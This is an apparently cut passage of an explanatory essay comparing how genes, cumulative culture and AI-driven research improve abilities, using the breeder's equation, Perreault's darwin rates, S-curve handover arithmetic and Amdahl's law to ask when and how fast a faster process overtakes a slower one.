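# When Faster Improvement Processes Overtake Slower Ones: Genes, Culture and AI Research

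## Genes, culture and AI research as processes of improvement

Human abilities have improved mainly through genetic evolution and cumulative culture. In genetic evolution, the older process, natural selection changes bodies and brains over many generations. In cumulative culture, people learn from one another and build up knowledge and techniques over generations, until the result is beyond what any one person could invent alone. Genetic evolution produced the brains that made cumulative culture possible, and culture then became the main source of new abilities. Some AI researchers expect a similar shift in their own field, with AI systems replacing human researchers as the main source of progress. Comparing the two cases requires a description that fits both and a clear definition of "overtaking".

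### Variation, selection and retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell's 1965 phrase "blind variation and selective retention" describes processes of improvement well. He used it to explain human creativity by analogy with natural selection, according to the Cultural Evolution Society's *Darwin's curious parallel*. A source produces variants, a test selects among them, and a store keeps the winners, so the next round starts from a better place. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, later argued that this kind of explanation applies far outside biology, wherever one thing has come to fit another.

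Human adaptation to cold shows how genetic evolution goes through these steps. People from tropical Africa moved into cold parts of Eurasia. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes made some of their children a little stockier than others. Stocky bodies lose less heat, so these children survived slightly more often and passed on their genes. Over many generations, the population grew stockier. Each round took a human generation and didn't require anyone to understand the process.

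*Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2010) points out that the same migrants first coped with the cold through clothing, shelter and fire, and that their bodies changed only later. Cultural variants arise partly from copying errors, which resemble mutations, and partly from deliberate trial and thought. People select among these variants largely by choice, preferring to copy those who look successful or prestigious. They retain variants through social learning, which is where culture differs most from genes. A seamstress can learn a better stitch from an unrelated neighbour at any age, and the stitch can reach everyone within one generation.

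Winter clothing among the Central Inuit shows what many such rounds can produce. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes parkas made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness, with hoods edged in wolverine fur that sheds frost. The women who sewed them used bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. Sir John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846, and everyone on it eventually died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904, learned clothing, seal hunting and dog sledding from the Netsilik, and survived. The comparison is imperfect because lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men. But they had two years and plenty of intelligence, and still lacked the solutions the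 Netsilik had retained over generations.

Retention is easy to overlook because humans are so good at it. Boyd told the podcast host Joseph Walker, in *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, about a macaque colony near Zurich in which one monkey learned to rake in crabapples with a stick. The others became very interested in sticks, but none of them learned to rake, so the colony had no way to keep the useful variant. Good selection can make up for rather poor copying. In an experiment by the cognitive scientist Bill Thompson that Boyd described in the same interview, people had to find a good sorting procedure, and only about 10% managed it alone. About half of those who tried to copy someone else's procedure got it wrong. Yet when people could see how much each procedure had earned, the best one spread through the whole group. Without that information, it stayed about as common as it would have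 been if people had only invented it independently.

AI research by humans is a branch of cumulative culture. A researcher alters a training method, tests it against the old one, and publishes it or adds it to the shared code if it performs better. In AI-driven research, AI systems do some or all of this. The clearest example so far is "autoresearch", which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, built in March 2026. An AI agent reads the code that trains a small language model, thinks of a change, edits the code and trains the model for about five minutes. According to VentureBeat, the agent keeps the change if the model's prediction error falls; otherwise it restores the old code and tries again. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes produced an 11% speed-up in training a larger model.

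Critics replied that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, a family of older methods that also search automatically for better model designs. AutoML systems mostly generate variants at random or with evolutionary algorithms, whereas Karpathy's agent could read research papers, form a hypothesis and learn from its earlier failures. In that respect, autoresearch is more like culture than AutoML is, since AutoML works more like genetic evolution. However, the agent was improving a separate, much smaller model, with 630 lines of code and a test that took minutes. Karpathy conceded that the work is far more complex at the scale of a leading lab, but insisted that all the leading labs would do it.

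### Dual inheritance theory

The scientific study of how genes and culture interact began with an argument about race. In the 1960s the physicist William Shockley and the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen attributed racial differences in measured intelligence to heredity. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), these claims drove two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, to add culture to mathematical models of inheritance. In their first models, from 1973, a child could acquire a trait from its parents or from other members of the group. Parents can pass on habits as well as genes, and both make children resemble them, so resemblance alone does not prove that a trait is genetic. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, covered the different routes of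 transmission at length.

Peter Richerson, an ecologist, had to help teach a course on human ecology in the early 1970s and could not find an adequate account of how cultural adaptations arise, according to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (Brinitzer, 2024). Robert Boyd, who had studied physics, supplied the mathematics. The two proposed that culture is a "second system of inheritance", so predicting what a person will do requires knowing the person's genes, environment and "culture-type". They called this approach dual inheritance theory and set it out in full in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

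The basic form of the models is simple. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, start from an ordinary genetic model, in which the change in the frequency $p$ of a gene variant depends on that frequency and on the environment $E$:

$$\Delta p = F(p, E)$$

If behaviour also depends on what people learn from others, one equation is not enough. Let $q$ be the frequency of a cultural variant, and the system becomes

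$$\Delta p = F(p, q, E), \qquad \Delta q = G(p, q, E).$$

Suppose $p$ stands for genes that build a stocky body and $q$ for the practice of sewing fitted clothes. Fitted clothes let people live further north, where a stocky body is an advantage, so a rise in $q$ alters the selection on $p$. Genes that affect people's ability to learn sewing would, in turn, affect the spread of $q$. Researchers call this two-way influence gene-culture coevolution.

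An obvious objection is that culture copies too badly to evolve. Genes come in discrete units and replicate almost perfectly, whereas a learner blends what several people do and gets some of it wrong. Boyd and Richerson answered with a small model, which McElreath and Henrich retell. Each learner observes two people and adopts the average of their behaviour, with an error of variance $\varepsilon$ in each observation. If behaviour in the population has variance $V$, then after one round of learning the variance is

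$$V' = \tfrac{1}{2}(V + \varepsilon).$$

Averaging halves the variation each time, and copying errors add some back. These effects balance when $V' = V$, which gives $V = \varepsilon$. Copying errors therefore maintain a permanent supply of variation for selection to act on, whereas with perfect copying, blending would eventually remove all differences. The result shows only that variation persists. Whether a particular complicated skill survives depends on how much error it can tolerate and how well people choose whom to copy.

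Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson published the third founding book, *Genes, Mind and Culture*, in 1981. Wilson explained it on BBC radio the following year, in a discussion printed as Maddox, Wilson and colleagues (1984), *Genes, Mind and Culture*. Wilson said that genes give the mind "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in perception, memory and emotion that make some cultural choices much more likely than others. For instance, people who share a household in early childhood tend to avoid sex with each other as adults. Culture also affects which biases help people survive, and so which genes spread.

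That sounds much like Boyd and Richerson's view, but the balance of power between genes and culture is different. Richerson told Brinitzer that he and Boyd saw the two as roughly equal, and that Wilson's model had no real cultural transmission. Feldman and Laland (1996) likewise assign Lumsden and Wilson to sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection, even though Lumsden and Wilson used the label "gene-culture coevolution". Most of the field now sees genes and culture as roughly equal. *Not by Selection Alone* describes them as separate but deeply intertwined inheritance systems, whose joint effects are often adaptive and occasionally harmful.

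### What it means to overtake

One process can overtake another by changing faster, by producing more of the current progress, or by determining the direction of both. These can happen at very different times.

Culture probably changed faster than genes from the beginning, because a new habit, unlike a new gene, can spread within a lifetime. That speed did not by itself make culture the main source of improvement. Richerson and colleagues infer from living apes that culture has been at least a minor part of our lineage's abilities since the last common ancestor with chimpanzees. The oldest known stone tools date from 3.3 million years ago. In the interview with Walker, Boyd saw clear evidence of cumulative culture, which builds on itself, only from 300,000 to 500,000 years ago, though he would bet on at least a million. Stone tools show only part of what early humans could do, and these dates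 may change. Even so, our lineage seems to have had some culture for a very long time before that culture became cumulative.

A process's contribution to total progress depends on how fast it works and how many abilities it can improve. Suppose there are a thousand equally important abilities, and culture improves one of them a hundred times as fast as genes improve each of the other 999. Culture then supplies only about 9% of total progress. It contributes more than genes only if it can improve more abilities or if its speed advantage grows much larger.

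It is harder to settle which of the two, genes or culture, directs the other. Wilson's side of the debate held that genes keep culture "on a leash", so that culture may change quickly but only in directions that inherited biases allow. Waring and Wood (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* and concluded that culture is probably driving human evolution. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had taken a similar view, and usefully distinguished speed from direction. *Claude Lévi-Strauss as a humanist forerunner of cultural macroevolution studies* quotes his remark that people's ways of life largely determine "the rhythm of their biological evolution and its direction".

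One problem with the idea that genes hold culture on a leash is that it can be made to fit any evidence. In the BBC discussion, the philosopher Anthony Quinton challenged Lumsden and Wilson's statement that even a mind with no biases must owe its indifference to its genes. By that reasoning, Quinton said, the police determine the writing of nature poetry, because they do nothing to stop it. His objection is sound, because a claim that genes set the direction of culture has content only if it rules out some cultures that people might otherwise have had.

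Autoresearch shows that the three kinds of overtaking can happen separately. The agent tried changes faster than a person could. It also found all 20 of the improvements, so it made all of the measured progress in this very small project. But Karpathy had chosen the goal and the test, which determined what counted as an improvement, and had set the limits on what the agent could change.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of overtaking for machines in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defined the "crossover" as the point after which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it. This definition concerns the system's contribution, so the system need not work faster than its developers or choose its own goals. In the book's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going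 into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom expected a feedback loop to begin at the crossover, because once most of the effort comes from the system, each gain in intelligence also increases the effort behind the next.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives an example that shows how far an ordinary useful tool falls short of crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. This speeds up the work of Google's own staff, but if they spend 0.5% of their day searching, they save only 0.05% of it, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products ran every part of the employees' lives, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the guide counts that as crossover. A stricter reading would not, because a company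 may depend on its own products for everything it does and still owe most of its progress to its people. The crossover between human researchers and AI depends on how much slower progress would be without the AI, rather than on how much of the work passes through it.

Bostrom also had a single system in mind, and counted the rest of the world among the "others" who work on it. AI-driven research as a whole could produce more than half of AI progress even if no single system did most of the work of improving itself.

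### Sudden by which clock?

Whether one process overtook another gradually or abruptly depends on the timescale. Lumsden and Wilson proposed a "thousand-year rule", which holds that some genetic evolution of the mind can easily happen in 30 or 40 generations, or about 1,000 years. A geneticist would find that startlingly fast, but the change would be too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

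According to Edge's *Biological and Cultural Evolution*, culture replaced biology as the driving force of evolution about 50,000 years ago. Such a round figure could easily hide a transition lasting 10,000 years. That is 300 to 400 generations by Lumsden and Wilson's estimate, but only about 0.3% of the time since the first known stone tools. The transition would look abrupt on a diagram of human prehistory, even though people living through it would have noticed no change for more than a hundred successive lifetimes.

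Boyd and Richerson's account of why culture evolved rests on the same point. Genes can adapt to an environment that changes slowly enough, and individuals can learn to handle changes within their own lives. Culture has the advantage, the two told Walker, when conditions such as climate shift over hundreds of years or a thousand, which is too fast for genes to track.

Bostrom measured AI takeoff in calendar time: minutes to days for a fast one, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Calendar time is useful for asking whether governments could react, but a better measure for comparing AI with human evolution is how many cycles of the slower process fit into the change. A century, which Bostrom would call slow, covers three or four human generations and leaves almost no time for genetic change. Two days would be fast on Bostrom's scale and too short for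 a human research team to finish much, but Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in that time.

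## How much faster culture changes than genes

Plant and animal breeders use a simple formula to predict how quickly selection will change a trait. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, apply it to genes and culture alike, which makes it possible to see where culture's speed comes from:

$$\Delta Z = \frac{h^2 S}{G}$$

$\Delta Z$ is the change in a trait's average value per unit of time. The selection differential, $S$, is the difference between the average of those who pass the trait on and the average of the whole population. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from inherited differences. In this equation, it is the fraction of the selected parents' advantage that reaches the next generation. $G$ is the generation time.

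*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* lists ways breeders can change every term: running better trials, which raises $h^2$; keeping fewer candidates, which raises $S$; and shortening the time from one cross to the next, which lowers $G$.

### The breeder's equation for genes and for culture

For genes, $G$ is the average age of parents when their children are born. In their 2021 review, Waring and Wood put it at two to three decades for humans. For culture, it is the average time between learning something and passing it on, which they put at anywhere from seconds to decades. The lower figure is misleading for most skills. People can pass on a rumour within seconds because they don't have to check whether it works, but a new way of sewing a parka takes a winter of wear to test. The speed of improvement depends on the cycle time, the time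 a process needs to produce a variant, test it and pass it on. For many useful skills that is months or years, which is still much shorter than a human generation.

Culture's advantage is least certain for heritability. Copying errors reduce heritability, and people copying a skill make far more errors than cells copying DNA. Waring and Wood list a mutation rate of 11% for culture and one of 0.5 per billion DNA letters per year for genes, though the units differ, so the ratio of the two figures is meaningless. But a teacher can correct a pupil's mistakes until the pupil's work matches, which a parent can't do with a child's genes. Genetic heritability in animals is typically low anyway, because the environment causes so much of the variation. Waring and Wood conclude that cultural heritability varies a lot between skills and can be quite high.

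Selection works differently in the two systems because a child has only two genetic parents but may learn from dozens of people. Averaging over many teachers pulls the learner towards the population average, which lowers $S$. But learners also choose whom to learn from. If everyone in a camp learns to sew from the two best seamstresses, these cultural "parents" are far better at sewing than the average member of the camp. Waring and Wood expect the effect of choosing to outweigh the effect of averaging in many areas of life, making cultural $S$ much higher than any $S$ produced by natural selection. This requires learners to know who is doing well, as Thompson's sorting experiment showed.

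An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Suppose that people can stay out in the winter cold for four hours on average, and that those who survive to have children average 4.1 hours, so $S = 0.1$. If $h^2 = 0.3$ and $G = 25$ years, genetic evolution gives

$$\Delta Z = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{25} = 0.0012 \text{ hours per year},$$

or a little over an hour per thousand years. Now suppose people copy the clothing of neighbours who can stay out for five hours, so $S = 1$. They reproduce half of the advantage, and five years pass between learning to make the clothes and teaching someone else. Culture then gives

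$$\Delta Z = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{5} = 0.1 \text{ hours per year}.$$

On these figures, culture changes 83 times as fast as genes. Stronger selection contributes a factor of 10, the shorter generation a factor of 5, and better heritability only 1.7. Because the factors multiply, culture can be much faster overall without a huge advantage in any one of them.

This pace could not last long, though. $S$ depends on differences between people, and once everyone wears the best coat in the district, there is nobody better to copy. Progress then stops until someone makes a better coat. A short generation time therefore doesn't guarantee fast improvement. Stone tools stayed nearly the same for almost two million years, although their makers could presumably teach a technique in much less than a biological generation.

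The equation also omits one of culture's main advantages. A seamstress can improve a pattern before teaching it, whereas parents cannot improve their genes before passing them on. Suppose nobody in the example chooses whom to copy, so $S = 0$, but each learner's tinkering adds 0.1 hours of protection. The average still rises by 0.02 hours per year, about 17 times the genetic rate. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* analyses this with the Price equation, a more general formula that separates change due to selection from change during transmission. Laboratory experiments have reproduced many of culture's orderly features without selection. If this also happens outside the laboratory, cultural evolution resembles genetic evolution more in its results than in how it works.

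Even for genes, the breeder's equation is accurate only under demanding assumptions. According to *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, the trait must cause the differences in reproduction, or the calculation must include every correlated trait that does. These conditions are plausible on a farm, where the breeder decides which animals reproduce, but much less so in the wild. They are also doubtful for culture, since people may copy a good hunter's lucky charm along with the hunter's spear. Waring and Wood use the equation only as a heuristic. It shows where culture's speed could come from, but we would have to measure how fast culture actually changes.

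### Measuring artefacts and animals in the same unit

The archaeologist Charles Perreault compared large samples of cultural and biological change in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), because until then the evidence that culture evolves faster than genes was anecdotal. Some anecdotes suggested the opposite. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the bodies of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change from year to year.

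Perreault collected 573 rates of cultural change from the archaeological literature, mostly for North American artefacts. They include changes in the length of arrowheads and other projectile points, the thickness of pottery walls, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the length of longhouses. The 503 biological rates come from body measurements of living and fossil animals. Perreault left out laboratory populations and animals whose surroundings people had disturbed.

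He expressed all the rates in darwins. If a trait has average size $x_1$ at one time and $x_2$ at a later time, and $\Delta t$ is the interval in millions of years, the rate is

$$r = \frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{\Delta t}.$$

One darwin is a change by a factor of $e$, about 2.72, per million years. If a style of arrowhead lengthens from 30 to 33 millimetres in a century, the rate is $\ln(1.1)/0.0001$, or about 953 darwins. Because the measure uses a logarithm, a 10% change counts the same for a finch's beak as for a longhouse. Perreault ignored the direction of change, so shrinking counted as much as growing.

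Before any correction, culture changed only modestly faster, at an average of 4,709 darwins against 3,187 for animals. The fastest cultural rate, 614,969 darwins for iron and steel points in Saskatchewan, was about twice the fastest biological rate. But these figures mix changes over very different lengths of time, and the length of time strongly affects the rate.

Suppose the arrowheads that grew by 10% in one century shrink back in the next. The rate is 953 darwins over the first century and zero over the two centuries together. Longer intervals include more of these reversals. Traits also have limits, since an arrowhead can only get so long before it flies badly. Once its length levels off, the total change stays about the same while the interval keeps growing, so the measured rate falls.

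*Fluctuating selection* reports that measured rates of evolution in animals fall almost in proportion to the time over which they are measured, for intervals of up to ten million generations. Biologists therefore find nearly the same total change over a short period as over a long one, as if each trait wandered around an optimum that moved very slowly. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because a rate is change divided by time and is here plotted against time. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* avoids this problem by fitting a line to each group and comparing the lines at the same time interval.

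Perreault did the same for culture and animals. With $t$ in millions of years, his fitted lines are

$$\ln r_{\text{culture}} = 1.71 - 0.599 \ln t, \qquad \ln r_{\text{animals}} = -1.38 - 0.793 \ln t.$$

They give the following typical rates.

| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Ratio | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
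| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 | 6% | 42% |

Culture's lead grows with time because measured rates of change fall less steeply for artefacts than for animals as the interval lengthens. Multiplying each rate by the interval shows that the typical amount of change grows as $t^{0.40}$ for artefacts and only as $t^{0.21}$ for animals. When the interval becomes a thousand times longer, artefacts change about 16 times as much and animals about 4 times as much. Perreault suggested that some benefits of culture may therefore appear only over long periods. He also offered the more mundane explanation that animals' bodies can respond to food and climate without genetic change, which may inflate the biological rates over short intervals.

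Other problems probably make cultural change look slower than it was. When one style of pottery suddenly replaces another, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the potters changed their methods or new people moved in. Perreault used only sequences that seemed continuous, so he may have missed some of the fastest cultural changes. When he removed the fossils from the biological sample, the gap between the faster cultural rates and the biological rates grew.

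A more serious limitation for dating when culture overtook genes is that darwins measure change rather than improvement. Pots may become thinner because thin pots heat faster, or just because they are in fashion. Perreault deliberately pooled useful and neutral traits because they are so hard to separate. His rates show how quickly culture can change things, which sets some limit on how quickly it can improve them.

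### Fifty times or 50 percent?

In a 2019 Arizona State University interview, *Archaeologist wants to hear the whole song of humans' past*, Perreault said the 2012 paper had found that culture changes "about 50 times faster than biology". He gave the same factor again in *Macroarchaeology*, a lecture for Cambridge (Perreault 2022). But the ratios in the table are 1.5 and 5.7, and if the two fitted lines were extended, they would differ by a factor of 50 only at intervals of about 70 million years.

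The 2012 paper does not state a factor of 50, but the figure probably comes from another of its analyses. Perreault also calculated the amount of change per generation, using 20 years for humans and each animal's own generation time. He left out the fossils because their generation times are uncertain. On a natural-log scale, the lines for culture and animals are 3.91 apart, and $e^{3.91}$ is almost exactly 50. The lines are nearly parallel, so the ratio hardly depends on the interval over which change is measured. (The paper calls the small difference in slope highly significant but gives it a standard error larger than the difference itself, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.) In the interview, Perreault went straight from the figure of 50 to the way culture frees humans from "generational time constraints", which fits this explanation. However, he described the comparison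 as one with the fossil record, which does not fit, because the per-generation analysis excluded fossils.

Counting by generations makes such a difference because many of the animals breed young. Suppose a population of mice with a one-year generation and a style of pottery both change by 1% a year. Per generation, the mice change by 1% and the pottery by about 22%, because the pottery's change compounds over a human generation of 20 years.

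The calendar comparison shows how well people's tools can keep up with a changing climate compared with other animals' bodies, and over a thousand years culture's lead is about sixfold. A factor of around 50 is the better estimate of how much faster culture changes than *human* genes, because it compares culture with a species that breeds as slowly as humans.

Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* gives another figure based on the same paper, reporting that artefacts evolve 50 percent faster than organisms from year to year. This figure comes from the ratio of 21,989 to 14,707 darwins.

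In a 2020 study, the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues found that culture and wild animals changed at about the same pace. They measured traits in 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 medical articles, including loud guitars in the songs and engine power in the cars. They then compared the results with long-term studies of wild animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. Leroi's explanation was that people like what is familiar. Guitar rock goes out of fashion and comes back, so music changes a lot from year to year but not much over 50 years.

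Perreault objected in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the moths and snails in the comparison have generations of about a year. He said the useful question is how fast they would evolve if they lived as long as people. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of these cultural traits evolves faster than human biology. But he defended the comparison by arguing that a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to appear.

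If Leroi is right that a cultural generation lasts one year, his result is good evidence that cycle time accounts for most of culture's speed. Songs and moths with equal generation times change at similar rates, so $h^2S$ must be roughly the same for both, and culture changes faster than human genes mainly because $G$ is smaller. The factor of 50 also supports this, since it drops to 2.5 per generation if a cultural generation lasts one year instead of 20. However, the one-year figure is only a guess, and it fits pop songs better than pottery. Leroi's team also had no suitable data on computers or phones, which he expected to evolve very fast compared with living things.

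### Why recent change looks faster than it is

Culture appears to have sped up enormously in the archaeological record, partly because of how archaeologists have to measure change. Much of the older record has disappeared, so they measure ancient change over long intervals and recent change over short ones. With Perreault's slope of −0.599, a typical cultural process looks about 16 times as fast when measured over a decade as when measured over a millennium, even if the process itself has not changed.

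In Perreault's fitted model, a cultural change that happened ten times as long ago looks about 44% slower. He concluded that the length of the intervals over which changes are measured explains at least part of this apparent acceleration. His result leaves open whether culture actually accelerated. To settle that, archaeologists would have to compare ancient and recent changes over equal intervals.

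*Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) proposes a further correction, for population. Biologists can reasonably measure evolution in calendar years if mutations arise at a steady rate. But cultural innovations come from people, and far more people are alive today than in the Neolithic. If time were scaled by the number of people alive, the modern pace of change would look much slower. The effect of short intervals is an illusion of measurement, but a larger population really does produce more new ideas per year, even if each person is no more inventive.

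Short intervals can mislead people about AI in the same way. Karpathy's autoresearch agent took two days to find changes that sped up training by 11%. If it found another 11% every two days for a year, training would become about 190 million times as fast. That is unrealistic because the easiest improvements run out and some gains do not combine.

### What an ordinary mammal would have needed

Perreault later took a different approach in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), using the spread of humans over the Earth to estimate how much culture had achieved. According to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet*, he gathered range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammals and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then worked out how the size of a group's range relates to three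 signs of how much it has evolved: its age, its number of species and the variation in its members' body sizes.

From these relationships he estimated that a typical group of mammals would need about 88 million years, 2,200 separate species and enormous differences in body size to spread as widely as humans have. *Homo sapiens* took about 300,000 years and remained one species. According to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, all eight billion people together are less genetically diverse than individual populations of chimpanzees.

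Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of human cultural groups. Humans live almost everywhere, but they have split into cultures that each specialise in their own surroundings, much as other mammals have split into species. The Inuit might not survive long in the Kalahari, or Kalahari hunter-gatherers in Greenland.

The factor of 300 comes from dividing 88 million years by 300,000, and both numbers are open to question. The 88 million years is an estimate based on the relationship between age and range. Humans occupy as much land as all other mammals combined, which puts them at the extreme end of that relationship, where there are few groups to check the estimate against. The 300,000 years begin with *Homo sapiens*, but earlier human species had already taken stone tools out of Africa and into much of Eurasia. Counting from two million years ago would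 reduce the factor to 44, which would still be a very large acceleration.

Whether culture caused humans to spread so far is less certain. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the cause could be cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some combination of these. Cooperation and language are not really separate from culture, since children learn their language and many of their group's rules for cooperating from other people. Individual intelligence is more distinct from culture. The fate of Franklin's expedition suggests that intelligence is not enough in an unfamiliar place, but Perreault's range maps cannot separate its effect from that of culture, because humans had both.

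## The arithmetic of one process overtaking another

Culture changes about 50 times as fast as human genes, but we can't tell from that figure when culture overtook genes or how long the change took. Both depend on how much each process contributed at first and how quickly the balance shifted.

### Two independent processes

Suppose that genes and culture improve human abilities without affecting each other. Genes add $Ae^{at}$ per year and culture adds $Be^{bt}$. $A$ and $B$ are the contributions at the start, $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which these contributions grow, and $b$ is greater than $a$. The ratio of culture's contribution to that of genes is

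$$R(t) = \frac{B}{A}\,e^{(b-a)t}.$$

The crossover is the moment when the faster process begins to contribute more than half of current progress. That happens when $R = 1$, at time

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(A/B)}{b-a}.$$

Culture's share of current progress is $R/(1+R)$, which works out as

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-a)(t-t^*)}}.$$

This is an S-curve. The share creeps up at first, rises fastest at the crossover and levels off as it nears 100%. The handover is the period in which the share goes from 10%, where the ratio is 1/9, to 90%, where the ratio is 9. The ratio therefore has to grow 81-fold, which takes

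$$T = \frac{\ln 81}{b-a},$$

or 6.3 doublings of the ratio. If the ratio doubles every six months, the handover lasts 3.2 years. If it doubles every 50,000 years, the handover lasts about 317,000 years, slightly longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

$A$ and $B$ affect the date of the crossover but not the length of the handover. A process that starts at a millionth of the other's size needs about 20 doublings of the ratio to match it in size. At six months per doubling, that takes ten years, and its share stays below 1% for more than six and a half of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

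All this assumes exponential growth, which may be wrong even for the modern economy. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. If two processes each add a fixed amount per year, their shares of current progress stay the same. One can overtake the other only if something else, such as a new way of doing research, changes those amounts.

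The handover formula can mislead when applied directly to AI companies. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work largely on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. The ratio of this work to the rest therefore grew 35-fold, or about one doubling a month. At that pace, the whole handover would take little more than six months. But these figures are shares of the work, and the other 74% still has to be done before a project is finished.

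### When one process has to wait for the other

Suppose a project takes time $T_0$, and AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the project now takes $(1-f)T_0 + fT_0/k$. The total speed-up is

$$m = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the same argument about computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work. AI agents correspond to the processors, and the work that needs new human thinking corresponds to the part that cannot speed up.

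| Fraction of work sped up | Total speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | none |

Even if Anthropic's 26% were a share of the original working time and AI did that share instantly, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. This leaves out AI's help with much of the rest. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar example for chip design. If writing the design takes a fifth of the time and AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole job goes 1.235 times as fast.

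Most of the gain in speed comes when automation is nearly complete. If 90% of the work runs 100 times as fast, the remaining 10% takes up 92% of the total time. Automating nine-tenths of that remainder to run at the same rate adds about five times as much speed as all the earlier automation.

The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers can invert a matrix in an instant, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Faster economic growth therefore requires automating the vast majority of these links, so the large gains come late. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's example that an ordinary desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner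 is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the productivity of machines at individual tasks grows at least 3 percentage points per year faster than that of workers. If the two processes were independent, a 3-point gap would mean that the handover took about 146 years. In a real economy, tasks depend on one another, so the machines' faster improvement helps mainly when a task moves from people to machines.

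Amdahl's law is too pessimistic in some cases, because it assumes that people do the same project in the same way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which assumes that people use the extra power to do more work in the same time. A team that spends half its week choosing experiments and half running them could finish its old programme in half the time, or it could run 100 times as many experiments every week. Running more experiments is much better if they are worth running, but nearly useless if the team has only a few good ideas to test.

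People can also partly make up for a scarce kind of work with a plentiful one, for instance by testing ten designs instead of thinking hard about which is best. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes this in a model of AI research. Let $\alpha$ be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and $\sigma$ a number between 0 and 1 for how well one task can stand in for another. With unlimited AI labour, research output could rise to at most

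$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the human researchers could produce alone. At $\sigma = 0$, no task can replace any other, and this is Amdahl's limit. Tadepalli uses $\sigma = 0.61$, which makes an enormous difference. The limit rises from 2 to about 6 when AI can do half the tasks, and from 10 to about 370 when it can do 90%. How near full automation the large gains come therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$, which is hard to measure.

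AI labour is also limited by the fixed stock of computers it runs on. Suppose these supply the equivalent of nine AI researchers for every human one. In Tadepalli's model, research output then cannot exceed ten times the human level, even if AI learns to do every task. Past 90% automation, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. More efficient AI would raise that limit, but any tasks that only humans can do would still hold back output.

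### The share a speed-up implies

If AI makes progress $m$ times as fast, then without AI only $1/m$ of the current progress would be happening. AI's share is the rest:

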